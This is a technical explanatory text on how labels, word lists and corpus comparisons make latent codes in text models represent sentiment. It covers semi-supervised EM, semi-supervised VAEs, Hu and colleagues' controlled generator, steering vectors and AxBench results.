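Pang and Wu gave their model two symbols for Yelp reviews, one for each sentiment. They write that there are several ways to cluster reviews into two categories, so "the sentiment attribute is not identifiable". For that experiment they trained the model with sentiment labels.

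### Latent codes since 2025

Much recent work uses codes more to improve generation than to represent attributes people can name, but it runs into the same difficulties. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that predicts vectors, which a decoder turns into tokens. The first version of its autoencoder reconstructed text almost perfectly, but a tiny error in a vector could make it decode to completely unrelated text. After the developers added a KL penalty, some coordinates collapsed to the prior. Randomly deleting 15% of the vector's entries during training made the codes more robust, and the final decoder recovered more than 99.9% of tokens from noisy vectors. This robustness makes nearby codes decode to the same text, but it does not give any coordinate a meaning.

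Other designs limit what the decoder can do alone. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) uses a decoder that produces all tokens in parallel, so the codes have to carry the order of the text. *Cosmos* (2025) notes that some earlier systems first generated a code by diffusion, which refines random noise in steps, and then passed it to a powerful word-by-word decoder. Such a decoder makes it hard to tell how much the code contributes.

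*DiLaDiff* (2026) tests that contribution by decoding ten sentences from one code with different random seeds, then comparing their similarity to one another with their similarity to sentences from a second code. The paper concludes that the codes carry meaning while the decoder adds variety. The test does not identify which aspects of meaning a code controls, so a pair of codes could differ in topic, sentiment or both.

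Researchers still use labels when they want sentiment specifically. For example, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) looks for sentiment in diffusion language models with sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. To find the relevant features, it runs labelled positive and negative film reviews through the model and measures how much each feature's average activation differs between the two groups.

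## How labelled examples select one code

Labels like those Pang and Wu used for Yelp reviews can select one code when more unlabelled reviews cannot. The reason lies in the training objective.

### What a label adds to the objective

Suppose that some texts in a corpus, the set $L$, have a label $y$ for the intended attribute, and that the rest, the set $U$, have none. The researcher decides in advance which value of the code goes with which label, for instance that value 1 means "positive". Apart from a prior on the parameters, the log-likelihood that Nigam and colleagues maximise has two terms:

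$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{x\in U}\log\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in L}\log\big[p(c{=}y)\,p(x\mid c{=}y)\big]$$

For a labelled text, only the value given by the label counts, so there is no sum over codes.

Now compare two equivalent codes, with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The sum inside the unlabelled term is $p(x)$, which is the same for both codes by definition, so unlabelled texts cannot separate them. In the labelled term, the joint probability of code and text equals $p(x)$ times the posterior $p(c{=}y\mid x)$. The factor $p(x)$ cancels again, which leaves

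$$\ell(\theta)-\ell(\theta')=\sum_{(x,y)\in L}\big[\log p_\theta(c{=}y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta'}(c{=}y\mid x)\big]$$

Equivalent codes therefore differ in likelihood only in how well they predict the labels. A code can predict them badly because it groups the texts by the wrong attribute, or because it has the right groups with the numbers swapped. Both faults lower the likelihood, so the labels select both the grouping and the number each group gets.

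### Two labels on four kinds of review

The corpus of four-word reviews separates these two effects. With a decoder that can model whole reviews, the topic, sentiment and parity codes all fit perfectly. Each code can be numbered in two ways, so there are six candidates.

Suppose a researcher labels one favourable book review "positive", meaning value 1. Three of the candidates put favourable book reviews under value 1 and assign the labelled review a joint probability of 1/4. The other three assign it zero. The three that remain possible are topic with books as value 1, sentiment with favourable reviews as value 1, and parity with favourable book reviews and unfavourable film reviews as value 1. The label has fixed the numbering of all three codes but has not ruled out any grouping.

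The effect of another label depends on which review gets it.

| Label added to "good book = positive" | Topic | Sentiment | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good film = positive | Ruled out | Fits | Ruled out |
| Bad book = negative | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
| Bad film = negative | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |

Labelling the good film is the only choice that leaves sentiment as the sole explanation. The good film differs from the good book in topic but has the same label, so neither topic nor parity can explain both labels. The bad film differs from the good book in both topic and sentiment, so either could explain the different labels. The choice of texts to label therefore matters as well as the number, because even a thousand labelled good books and a thousand labelled bad films would not separate topic from sentiment.

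Two positive labels are enough here only because the model requires two groups of equal size. If the sizes could vary, a code that assigned value 1 to everything except bad films would fit the corpus and both labels. The model's other assumptions can also replace a label. A decoder that draws words independently fits parity worse than sentiment, so with that decoder, labelling the bad book would also select sentiment.

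If the researcher labels reviews at random instead of choosing them, the probability that more than one grouping survives $n$ correct labels is

$$4\left(2^{-n}-4^{-n}\right)$$

That is 75% after two labels, 12% after five and 0.4% after ten.

### How quickly labels settle the choice

The same reasoning applies to longer lists of candidates. Suppose training has produced 1,000 codes. One is correct, and each of the others disagrees with the true labels on at least half of all texts. Labelling a randomly chosen text therefore has at least an even chance of eliminating any given wrong code. After 17 such labels, the probability that any wrong code remains is below 1%.

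This depends on the list being short. If a corpus has 10,000 different reviews and the decoder can represent any distribution over them, every way of dividing the reviews into halves fits equally well. There are about $2^{9993}$ such divisions, and 100 labels leave about $2^{9893}$. Those labels fix the code for the labelled reviews but put almost no constraint on the others. Labels can help determine the codes of new texts only if the model relates texts to one another, for example by giving similar codes to reviews that share words.

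Castelli and Cover, in papers of 1995 and 1996, analysed the case where only the naming remains. The two components are known and match the two classes, but their proportions are unknown, and so is which component belongs to which class. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the result for $l$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled examples, where $u$ is much larger than $l$:

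$$P_{\text{error}}-P_{\text{Bayes}}=O\!\left(\frac1u\right)+e^{-Dl+o(l)}$$

$P_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier, so the left side is the avoidable error. The part that comes from naming the components falls exponentially with the number of labels, at a rate set by how much the components overlap. For texts,

$$D=-\log\Big(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\sum_x\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\Big)$$

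where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the components and $\eta$ is the proportion of texts from component 1. If no text can come from both components, the sum is zero and a single label is enough.

In the earlier example of two equally common components, "great" has probability 0.5 in one and 0.1 in the other, "awful" has the reverse, and "plot" has 0.4 in both. For one word, the sum is $\sqrt{0.05}+\sqrt{0.05}+0.4$, or about 0.85. For a three-word review it is the cube of that, so each label multiplies the naming error by roughly 0.61. With 20-word reviews the factor is 0.036, because a longer review leaves less doubt about which component produced it.

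Ratsaby and Venkatesh covered a case where the components also have to be learned. As Sinha and Belkin summarise it, if the classes are two equally common bell curves in $d$ dimensions, the avoidable error is of order $d/u^{1/3}$, where $u$ is the number of unlabelled examples, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. Halving the first term therefore takes about eight times as many unlabelled examples. Labels are "exponentially more valuable" in this sense, but they are so effective only because the components have already been located using the unlabelled data.

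Both theorems assume that the components are the classes. Sinha and Belkin found that when the model is slightly wrong, the avoidable error falls exponentially only until it is about as large as the mismatch between the model and the data. After that, improvement requires a method that does not rely on the model, and the error falls much more slowly, at best in proportion to $1/\sqrt{l}$. Once the unlabelled examples have located the best-fitting components to within the size of the mismatch, more unlabelled examples do not help.

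### Labelled and unlabelled documents together

Nigam and colleagues tested the combination on real text. They first estimated each class's word probabilities from the labelled documents alone, then ran expectation-maximisation (EM) on all the documents, keeping the labelled ones in their given classes. They also added one to every word count so that no word had a probability of zero and no single odd label could rule out a solution.

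One test was to identify which of 20 internet discussion groups each article came from. The table compares a classifier trained on the labelled articles alone with one that also used 10,000 unlabelled articles.

| Labelled articles | Accuracy with labels only (%) | Accuracy with unlabelled articles too (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 35 |
| 40 | 27 | 43 |
| 300 | 52 | 66 |
| 5,500 | 76 | 78 |

To reach 70%, the classifier needed 2,000 labelled articles without the unlabelled ones and 600 with them.

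The improvement comes from vocabulary learned from unlabelled text, as an experiment on web pages from university computer science departments shows. In one run, Nigam and colleagues labelled a single page of each of four types: student, faculty, course and project. The only labelled course page was about artificial intelligence at Dartmouth, so the words that best predicted a course page at first included "intelligence", "artificial" and "dartmouth". The label tied a group of pages to the course type, and EM learned that group's vocabulary from the unlabelled pages. After two rounds of EM on 2,500 unlabelled pages, the best predictors included "lecture", "homework", "assignment" and "exam". Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% by the end of training.

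### When unlabelled texts outweigh the labels

On the same web pages, adding unlabelled data raised average accuracy from 40% to 55% with four labelled pages, but lowered it from 81% to 79% with 240. Nigam and colleagues suggest that the components that best explained the unlabelled pages did not quite match the four page types. Even with 240 labels, unlabelled pages made up 91% of the data.

Unlabelled texts can outweigh labels. For example, a topic code makes the five-word reviews twice as probable as a sentiment code does. If a researcher labels a random share of these reviews by sentiment, a model can still sort the unlabelled ones by topic and treat the labelled reviews of good films and bad books as exceptions. These exceptions lower the model's likelihood, but they outweigh the advantage of sorting by topic only once the researcher has labelled about 13% of the corpus, or one review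 in eight.

The number of labels needed therefore grows with the corpus. With 200 labels, sentiment fits better than topic in a corpus of 1,000 reviews but worse in a corpus of 2,000. EM may still return the sentiment code in the larger corpus, because it starts from the labelled reviews and stops at a local maximum. In that case the labels work by setting the starting point, and a more thorough search for the best fit would give a worse result because it would find the topic code.

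*Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) shows mathematically that this kind of deterioration occurs because unlabelled data can increase a classifier's bias, the error that remains however large the sample. More data, labelled or unlabelled, brings the estimate closer to the truth if the model is correct. With an incorrect model, the two kinds of data can lead to different solutions, so the solution that training approaches depends on their proportions.

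Nigam and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one multiplies the unlabelled term of the log-likelihood by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the corpus of 2,000 five-word reviews with 200 labels, any weight below about 0.76 makes sentiment the better fit again. They chose the weight by leaving out each labelled document in turn and checking how well the model classified it. With 240 labelled web pages, this procedure reduced the unlabelled pages' share of the total weight from 91% to 5%. Accuracy was then 82%, so the method avoided the loss but was not clearly better than using the labels alone.

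The other remedy is to model a class with several components. Nigam and colleagues tested this on Reuters news articles, training each classifier to separate one topic from all the others. Each classifier had 10 labelled articles on its topic, 40 on other topics and 7,000 unlabelled articles. The other topics numbered up to 89, and a single set of word probabilities describes such a mixture badly. With one component per class, adding the unlabelled articles reduced accuracy on seven of the ten topics tested. For corporate acquisitions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 81.3%, but using ten components for the other topics raised it to 93.1%.

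In a later chapter, Nigam and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's log-probability and its accuracy. For the discussion groups it was 0.98, so more probable models were also more accurate. For acquisitions, with one component per class, it was −0.99, so more probable models were less accurate. The most probable solution put most of the acquisitions articles in one component with an even larger number of articles on other subjects. With ten components for the other subjects, the correlation rose to 0.55, and more probable models tended to be more accurate, though less reliably than for the discussion groups.

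Someone still has to choose the number of components. The 93.1% figure comes from choosing the number that worked best on the test articles. When Nigam and colleagues chose it using only the labelled training articles, accuracy on acquisitions was 91.1%, and on four of the ten topics the model did worse than one that ignored the unlabelled articles. Fifty labels were often too few to both train the classifier and choose the number of components.

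Having few labels also makes a poor starting point more likely. The same chapter describes deterministic annealing, which raises the probabilities in the objective to a power $\beta$. When $\beta$ is near zero, the objective is smooth and has a single peak, but the data hardly affect it. The method follows that peak while slowly increasing $\beta$ to 1, which restores the original objective. Nigam and colleagues report that this finds more probable models than EM, and more accurate ones where probability and accuracy are correlated.

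### Choosing among trained models

Researchers can also train models without labels and then use labels to choose among them, as Xu and colleagues did with twenty labelled sentences. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, compared this approach with training on the labels. They trained more than 52,000 variational autoencoders on four sets of images, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images in each experiment. The theorem against unsupervised disentanglement does not apply here, because the labels give the true factors for some of the images.

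To select a model, the researchers trained groups of 36 without labels, varying the settings and random seeds, and scored each one on the labelled images. With only 100 of these images, the mutual information gap agreed well with most of the disentanglement measures they later computed on 10,000 test images. Another score, which requires training a classifier for each factor, was less reliable. One classifier had to distinguish 183 types of car, which is hard to learn from 100 images.

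Locatello and colleagues used labels in training by adding a term to the objective that pushes the first coordinate of the code towards the first factor, the second towards the second, and so on. This sets in advance which factor each coordinate should represent. They used 90% of the labelled images for this term and the rest to choose among the resulting models. In 70.5% of comparisons with 100 labels, this approach did better than using labels only to choose among models. Training an encoder only on the labelled images gave worse results than either approach.

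Rough labels worked almost as well as exact ones. In one test, Locatello and colleagues reduced every factor to at most five values. In another, they gave each label a 10% chance of being random. Training with 100 labels of either kind still beat selection with the same labels in about two-thirds of comparisons. But scrambling the order of a factor's values, as if star ratings ran 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, removed training's advantage. The added term treats neighbouring values as similar, so it helps only when their order is meaningful. The mutual information gap does not depend on the order, so scrambling does not affect selection by that score.

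Each of these labels normally gave the value of every factor in the image, so it contained more information than "positive" or "negative". An experiment whose labels covered just two factors is closer to labelling reviews only by sentiment. With 100 labelled images, training on the labels beat using them for selection in half of the comparisons. With 1,000, it did so in 62.6%. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. For reviews, that could mean marking the product type and a simple verdict instead of an exact star rating.

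## Training a text generator with a sentiment code

To write a positive or negative sentence on request, a generator needs one code for sentiment and another for everything else. Labels fix the meaning of the sentiment code, $c$, for example as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". The other code, $z$, is an unlabelled continuous vector that can hold the subject, wording and length.

### Treating a missing label as a hidden variable

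Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, built a VAE with these two codes. The model draws $c$ and $z$ independently from their priors, and a decoder turns the pair into an image or a text. When a text has a label, only $z$ is hidden, so the objective is the usual VAE bound with $c$ as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,c)}\big[\log p(x\mid c,z)\big]+\log p(c)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

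When a text has no label, $c$ is hidden too. A classifier, $q(c\mid x)$, estimates how probable each label is, and the objective averages the labelled bound over all the labels the text could have:

$$\mathcal{B}(x)=\sum_c q(c\mid x)\,\mathcal{L}(x,c)+H\big(q(c\mid x)\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is largest when the classifier is undecided.

Suppose $\mathcal{L}(x,c)$ is −40 nats for a certain review if the label is "positive" and −42 if it is "negative". If the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is −40.31. Its maximum, −39.87, is reached when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. Unlabelled reviews therefore train the classifier to give a higher probability to whichever label makes the review more probable under the decoder.

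The classifier appears only in $\mathcal{B}(x)$, so with these two objectives alone, the labelled examples would never train it directly. Kingma and colleagues therefore added a third term, the average of $\log q(c\mid x)$ over the labelled examples, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. As the earlier comparison of equivalent codes showed, the labels make the code represent sentiment rather than another grouping that fits the raw text equally well.

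The sum over labels makes training slower as the number of labels grows, because training evaluates the decoder once per label for each unlabelled text. That means two evaluations for a two-valued sentiment code, and it would mean 20 for a code for 20 discussion groups.

Kingma and colleagues tested the model on images. With labels for 100 of 50,000 handwritten digits, it misclassified 12% of the test digits, compared with 23% for a convolutional network. When the model generated images, changing $z$ with the label fixed altered the slant of the handwriting, and changing the label with $z$ fixed produced a different digit in the same style.

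### A decoder that ignores the label

The same method failed at first on text. *Variational Autoencoder for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2016) applied it to film reviews, using a standard recurrent decoder that received the label only before the first word. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each classifier got wrong.

| Labelled reviews | Labels only | Unlabelled reviews too, label given once | Unlabelled reviews too, label given at every word |
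|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 17.97 | 17.76 | 10.28 |
| 20,000 | 10.90 | 11.86 | 8.72 |

With the standard decoder, the unlabelled reviews hardly helped, and with 20,000 labels they made results worse. As in posterior collapse, the decoder learned to ignore its code, in this case the label. A review then has the same bound under both labels, say −41, and $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is highest when the classifier gives the two labels equal probability. The classifier therefore can't learn anything about sentiment from the unlabelled reviews.

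Xu, Sun and colleagues fixed this by feeding the label into the decoder at every word. To check the explanation, they measured how often a labelled review had a higher bound with the correct label than with the wrong one. This share rose slowly during training with the standard decoder. It rose quickly with the modified decoder, and the classifier's accuracy rose with it.

The modified model could also generate pairs of sentences from the same value of $z$ with opposite sentiment labels, such as "what a waste of time!!!" and "what a great movie!!!" The paper presents these pairs as "nice" examples, so they show that the model could do this, but not how often. For classification alone, a simpler method worked better. A classifier first trained as a language model had an error rate of 9.41% with 2,500 labels, and combining the two methods reduced it to 8.61%.

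### Using a classifier to train the generator

In the models above, $c$ matters only as far as it helps the decoder reconstruct a text word by word, and most words in a review have little to do with sentiment. Hu and colleagues instead gave $c$ its meaning by having a classifier, which they call a discriminator, assess the sentiment of whole generated sentences.

Training begins with a VAE on unlabelled sentences. The encoder produces $z$ from each sentence, but the sentiment code $c$ is drawn at random from its prior. A positive sentence is as likely to be paired with $c=0$ as with $c=1$, so $c$ cannot help reconstruct it. After this stage, the generator can write sentences, but $c$ does not yet represent any attribute.

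Training then alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator, $q_D(c\mid x)$, learns from labelled examples which texts are positive and which are negative. It also trains on the generator's own sentences, using the code that produced each sentence as its label. Because these labels are often wrong, the loss on generated sentences has a tenth of the weight of the loss on labelled examples, and an extra term rewards confident predictions.

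To train the generator, the method draws $z$ and $c$ at random, generates a sentence $\tilde G(z,c)$, and measures how well the discriminator can recover $c$ from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{c}=-\mathbb{E}_{p(z)\,p(c)}\big[\log q_D\big(c\mid \tilde G(z,c)\big)\big]$$

This is a loss, so lower is better. If the code is "positive" and the discriminator gives the sentence a 90% probability of being positive, the loss is 0.11. At 20% it is 1.61. A generator that ignores $c$ cannot get the average below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because its sentences carry no information about which of the two equally likely codes was used. To get below that, its sentences must depend on $c$, and the labels have already determined which value must produce positive sentences.

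Networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. But a small change in the generator's weights usually leaves its choice of word unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. During this part of training, Hu and colleagues therefore give the discriminator a blend of word vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities, instead of a single chosen word. If the generator gives "great" a probability of 0.7 and "awful" 0.3, the blend contains their vectors in those proportions. A small shift towards "great" then changes the discriminator's output slightly, so the gradient can pass back to the generator.

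Real sentences do not contain blended words, so the method moves each blend closer to a single word as training goes on. It divides the generator's word scores by a number called the temperature and lowers this number towards zero. In the example, the blend is 0.7 to 0.3 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.97 to 0.03 at 0.25. After training, the generator draws ordinary words.

### Keeping the rest of the sentence the same

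The loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ does not penalise the generator for changing other things along with the sentiment. It could write complaints about acting when $c=0$ and praise for plots when $c=1$, and the discriminator would still recover $c$. Hu and colleagues added what they call an independency constraint, which reuses the VAE's encoder, $q_E$, to read the free code back from the generated sentence:

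$$\mathcal{L}_{z}=-\mathbb{E}_{p(z)\,p(c)}\big[\log q_E\big(z\mid \tilde G(z,c)\big)\big]$$

If $z$ holds the subject of the sentence, changing the subject makes the encoder recover the wrong $z$, which raises the loss. The generator's full objective is the VAE loss plus 0.1 times $\mathcal{L}_c$ and 0.1 times $\mathcal{L}_z$.

The samples show the difference. In each pair below, $z$ stayed the same and only the sentiment code changed.

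| Training | Code set to "negative" | Code set to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| With the independence term | the film is strictly routine! | the film is full of imagination. |
| Without it | the acting is bad. | the movie is so much fun. |

Both pairs reverse the sentiment, but the pair generated without the term also changes the subject from the acting to the whole film. The paper prints only a few pairs for each version and does not count how often the subject changed, so the evidence that the term helps is only suggestive.

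The term also does not guarantee that the codes are independent. If $c$ is sentiment and $z$ is parity, as in the XOR example, the discriminator and the encoder can recover both codes from every review. Both losses can then reach their minimum even though flipping $c$ also changes the topic. A later section covers this leakage between codes.

### Results from sentences and from single words

Hu and colleagues trained the generator on about 1.4 million sentences of at most 15 words, taken from 350,000 film reviews. For comparison, they trained a semi-supervised VAE of the kind Kingma and colleagues proposed. Each model generated 30,000 sentences, and the researchers used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether each sentence matched its code. The table gives the percentage that matched.

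| Source of the labels | Semi-supervised VAE | Hu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 labelled sentences | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| 250 labelled sentences | 67.9 | 70.7 |
| 2,700 labelled words | 66.0 | 70.1 |

A generator that ignored the code would score about 50%. The new model scored higher than the other with every set of labels, but the number of labels made a bigger difference. Using 250 labeled sentences instead of 2,837 lowered each model's score by about 14 points, while the choice of model changed it by 3 or 4. With 250 labels, about three in ten of the better model's sentences did not have the sentiment the code specified.

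The word list did almost as well as the 250 sentences. Hu and colleagues trained the discriminator on single words labelled positive or negative, treating each as a complete sentence. This can work because the generator has already learned from unlabelled reviews how to build sentences around words such as "awful", so the list only has to match those words to codes. A semi-supervised VAE treats a labelled word as just a one-word text to reconstruct, which may be why its disadvantage was largest here. However, a discriminator trained only on single words has no labelled examples of phrases such as "not good".

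Hu and colleagues controlled tense in the same way, using 5,250 words and phrases marked as past, present or future, such as "was", "will be" and "in the future". They knew of no collection of sentences labelled for both sentiment and tense, but the method did not need one because each attribute has its own discriminator, so the labels can come from separate sources. A semi-supervised VAE would have to sum over every missing label. They give samples for tense but no accuracy. In one sample, "this was one of the outstanding thrillers of the last decade" became a sentence beginning "this will be one of the great thrillers". The tense is right, but "outstanding" also changed to "great", which the change of tense did not require.

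The paper also includes examples of failures, which it describes as occasional. In one pair, the negative sentence, "he is a horrible actor 's most part", is ungrammatical, and the positive sentence is "he 's a better actor than a standup". In another pair, "i just think so" and "i just think!", neither sentence expresses sentiment.

### The limits of a classifier as judge

The percentages in the table come from a classifier that was only 90% accurate on real sentences. If it made mistakes at the same rate on generated sentences, even a perfect generator would score 90%, and the true figures would be somewhat higher than the reported ones. But its error rate may differ on generated sentences, which can be odd in ways that real ones are not, and it has to label even nonsense as positive or negative.

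Human judges gave Hu and colleagues' method lower marks than a classifier did. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) used the method as a baseline for their own model on a harder task, reversing the sentiment of existing restaurant reviews while keeping their content. The next section describes their model, which learns from two corpora.

| Measure | Hu and colleagues' model | Shen and colleagues' model |
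|---|---|---|
| Correct sentiment, according to a classifier (%) | 83.5 | 78.4 |
| Correct sentiment, according to people (%) | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| Sentiment reversed and content kept, according to people (%) | 41.0 | 41.5 |

The classifier was 97.4% accurate on real sentences, so its usual error rate cannot explain the gap of about 13 points between it and the human judges. Part of the gap probably exists because the judges could answer "neither" when a sentence was neutral, contradictory or meaningless.

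The drop to 41% has a different cause, which is that the output can lose the content of the original sentence. Given "my goodness it was so gross", Hu and colleagues' model produced "my husband 's steak was phenomenal", which is positive and fluent but almost unrelated to the original. The 41% does not contradict the 85.1% in the earlier table, which was measured on sentences generated from random codes, with no original to match.

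Hu and colleagues ran one test that did not rely on the judge. They labelled generated sentences with their codes, added them to the training data for a new classifier, and tested it on real sentences labelled by people. When the only other labels came from the word list, the generated sentences raised accuracy from 70.1% to 73.3%. They must therefore have matched their codes often enough to be useful, but the test does not measure whether changing $c$ also changed other attributes.

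Scores from different corpora are also hard to compare. In *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (2018), the classifier used to score the outputs was 97% accurate on Yelp reviews but only 82% accurate on Amazon reviews.

Automatic measures of content have trouble distinguishing a change of style from an error of content. Changing "the soup was delicious" to "the soup was awful" replaces one word and changes only the sentiment, as intended. Changing it to "the salad was delicious" also replaces one word but changes the content, and a measure that counts shared words gives both the same score. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) confirmed with human ratings that similarity measures have this problem. It recommends measures that account for the intended change, and found that asking a large language model to judge gave the best results.

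### Prompts, examples and steering directions

Large language models can write favourable or unfavourable text without a designated code, but a person still has to specify the attribute they want. They can do this in a prompt with words such as "emphasise optimistic viewpoints", which work because the model learned their meaning during training. Fine-tuning specifies the attribute by training the model further on examples of the desired output. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it writes, and this direction usually comes from labelled texts.

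The common recipe for a steering direction is a difference of means. It takes $N$ pairs of texts, one positive ($x_i^+$) and one negative ($x_i^-$), and records the model's activations $a$ at some layer for each:

$$s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i^+)-a(x_i^-)\big]$$

During generation, the method adds $\lambda s$ to the activations at that layer, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A negative $\lambda$ reverses the effect. As in the four-word corpus, the choice of labelled texts matters. If both texts in a pair are about the same book, the subtraction removes most of the topic.

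*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports that a single difference-of-means direction reliably reversed the sentiment of Yelp sentences. Computing that direction requires knowing which sentences are positive and which are negative, although the paper calls the transfer unsupervised.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on summarising articles and conversations in a chosen tone. They computed the sentiment direction from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in sentiment and applied it to 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average sentiment score of news summaries from the smallest Llama model, with scores below zero indicating negative sentiment. With a neutral prompt and no steering, the score was −0.08.

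| Method | Aiming for negative | Aiming for positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

At a strength of 1, steering worked about as well as prompting, and at 2 its effect was much stronger. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. Braun and colleagues could use weaker steering when they combined it with a prompt. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt and a strength of 0.5 moved the average to about 0.5 in either direction. Without the prompt, this took a strength of about 1.5.

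Strong steering damaged the summaries, whereas prompting hardly affected their quality. Above a strength of about 2, the models began to invent events that suited the requested tone, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the direction. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. All the scores came from automatic measures, which, according to the paper, may miss subtle inventions.

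Braun and colleagues also checked whether steering one attribute changed others, the problem that Hu and colleagues' independence term addresses. Steering for sentiment left toxicity about the same, but steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxic text also made its summaries more negative. They attribute this difference to ordinary language, in which toxic text is usually negative but negative text is often not toxic.

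In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All of them had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the differences between the positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, so that their average represented most of them well.

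Sentiment may be easier to steer than most attributes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 varied concepts, with 144 labelled examples for each. A language model gave every generated text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes it zero. The table also shows how well each method detected the concept in existing text, measured as the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

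| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Producing the concept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Direction trained to detect and produce | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting produced concepts best, and its lead was larger on the bigger of the two Gemma models tested. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for producing them, so training on labels alone does not ensure that a direction that detects a concept can also produce it. The direction in the third row learned from the same labels but did better at producing concepts because its training also rewarded it for making the labelled examples more probable.

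The low score for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect poor names for their features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". The features they chose steered about as well as one of the fine-tuned models in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompts. The results are not fully comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and prompting also scored higher with these simpler labels. They also found that the language model used as a judge had given a concept score of 0 to several texts that clearly dealt with the requested topic.

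## Assumptions and comparisons between corpora in place of labels

Researchers can also rule out equivalent codes without labelling individual texts. They can build an assumption into the model, for example that "excellent" is a positive word, or train the model on two corpora that differ in the intended attribute. Each assumption rules out only some of these codes.

### Lists of positive and negative words

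Suppose nobody has labelled any of the four-word reviews, but the researcher requires that "great" come only from value 1 of the code and "awful" only from value 2. Every review contains one of these words, so the rule fixes the code for all of them, in effect labelling the whole corpus. The rule excludes the topic and parity codes, which put "great" under both values, and the sentiment code with its values swapped.

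Most words in real reviews are on no such list. Lin and He (2009) extended latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, in *Joint sentiment/topic model for sentiment analysis*. LDA gives every document its own mixture of topics. To produce each word, it draws a topic from that mixture and then a word from the topic's word probabilities. The extended model first draws a sentiment for the word (positive, negative or neutral), then a topic that depends on the sentiment, and finally a word from the distribution for that sentiment and topic.

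The three-valued code stands for sentiment because of the word list, not because of this structure alone. In *Weakly Supervised Joint Sentiment-Topic Detection from Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2012) point out that a model that draws the topic first and the sentiment second is the same model with its parameters rearranged, unless suitable priors are added. The prior on each word distribution contains one number per word, and the list sets that number to zero when the distribution's sentiment differs from the word's. For "excellent", the neutral and negative entries become zero, so only positive topics can produce the word.

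The list contained 1,584 positive and 2,612 negative words from general dictionaries of opinion words. In *A Comparative Study of Bayesian Models for Unsupervised Sentiment Detection*, Lin, He and Everson (2010) tested the simplest version of the model, with one topic per sentiment, on the five review collections that Dasgupta and Ng used. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

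| Collection | Model without word list | Model with word list | Eigenvector that people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 61.7 | 74.1 | 70.9 |
| Kitchen goods | 56.8 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| Electronics | 58.4 | 72.5 | 65.8 |
| DVDs | 53.5 | 66.3 | 70.8 |
| Books | 51.6 | 64.2 | 69.5 |

According to the 2012 paper, just counting the listed words in each review gave less than 60% on most of the collections. The model therefore learned something from the reviews too, presumably that certain unlisted words tend to occur alongside listed ones.

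The list constrains those unlisted words only indirectly, so subject matter can still enter the code. With several topics per sentiment, the example "positive" topic for books had words such as "food", "cook" and "cookbook", and the "negative" one had "war", "soldier" and "iraq". Lin and colleagues present these as topics that carry the right sentiment, but even a good book about war attracts grim words, so the code may have mixed opinion with subject. A fixed list also cannot handle words whose sentiment depends on the subject. The 2012 paper's example is "complicated", which may be a complaint about a role but praise for a plot.

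How the model uses the list also matters. The 2009 version used it only to set the starting point for training, which influences the solution reached but does not exclude any code. The 2010 version enforced the list at every step. Lin and He's abstract calls the original model "fully unsupervised", while the 2012 paper calls it "weakly supervised". The later description is more accurate, because somebody had to decide which words are positive.

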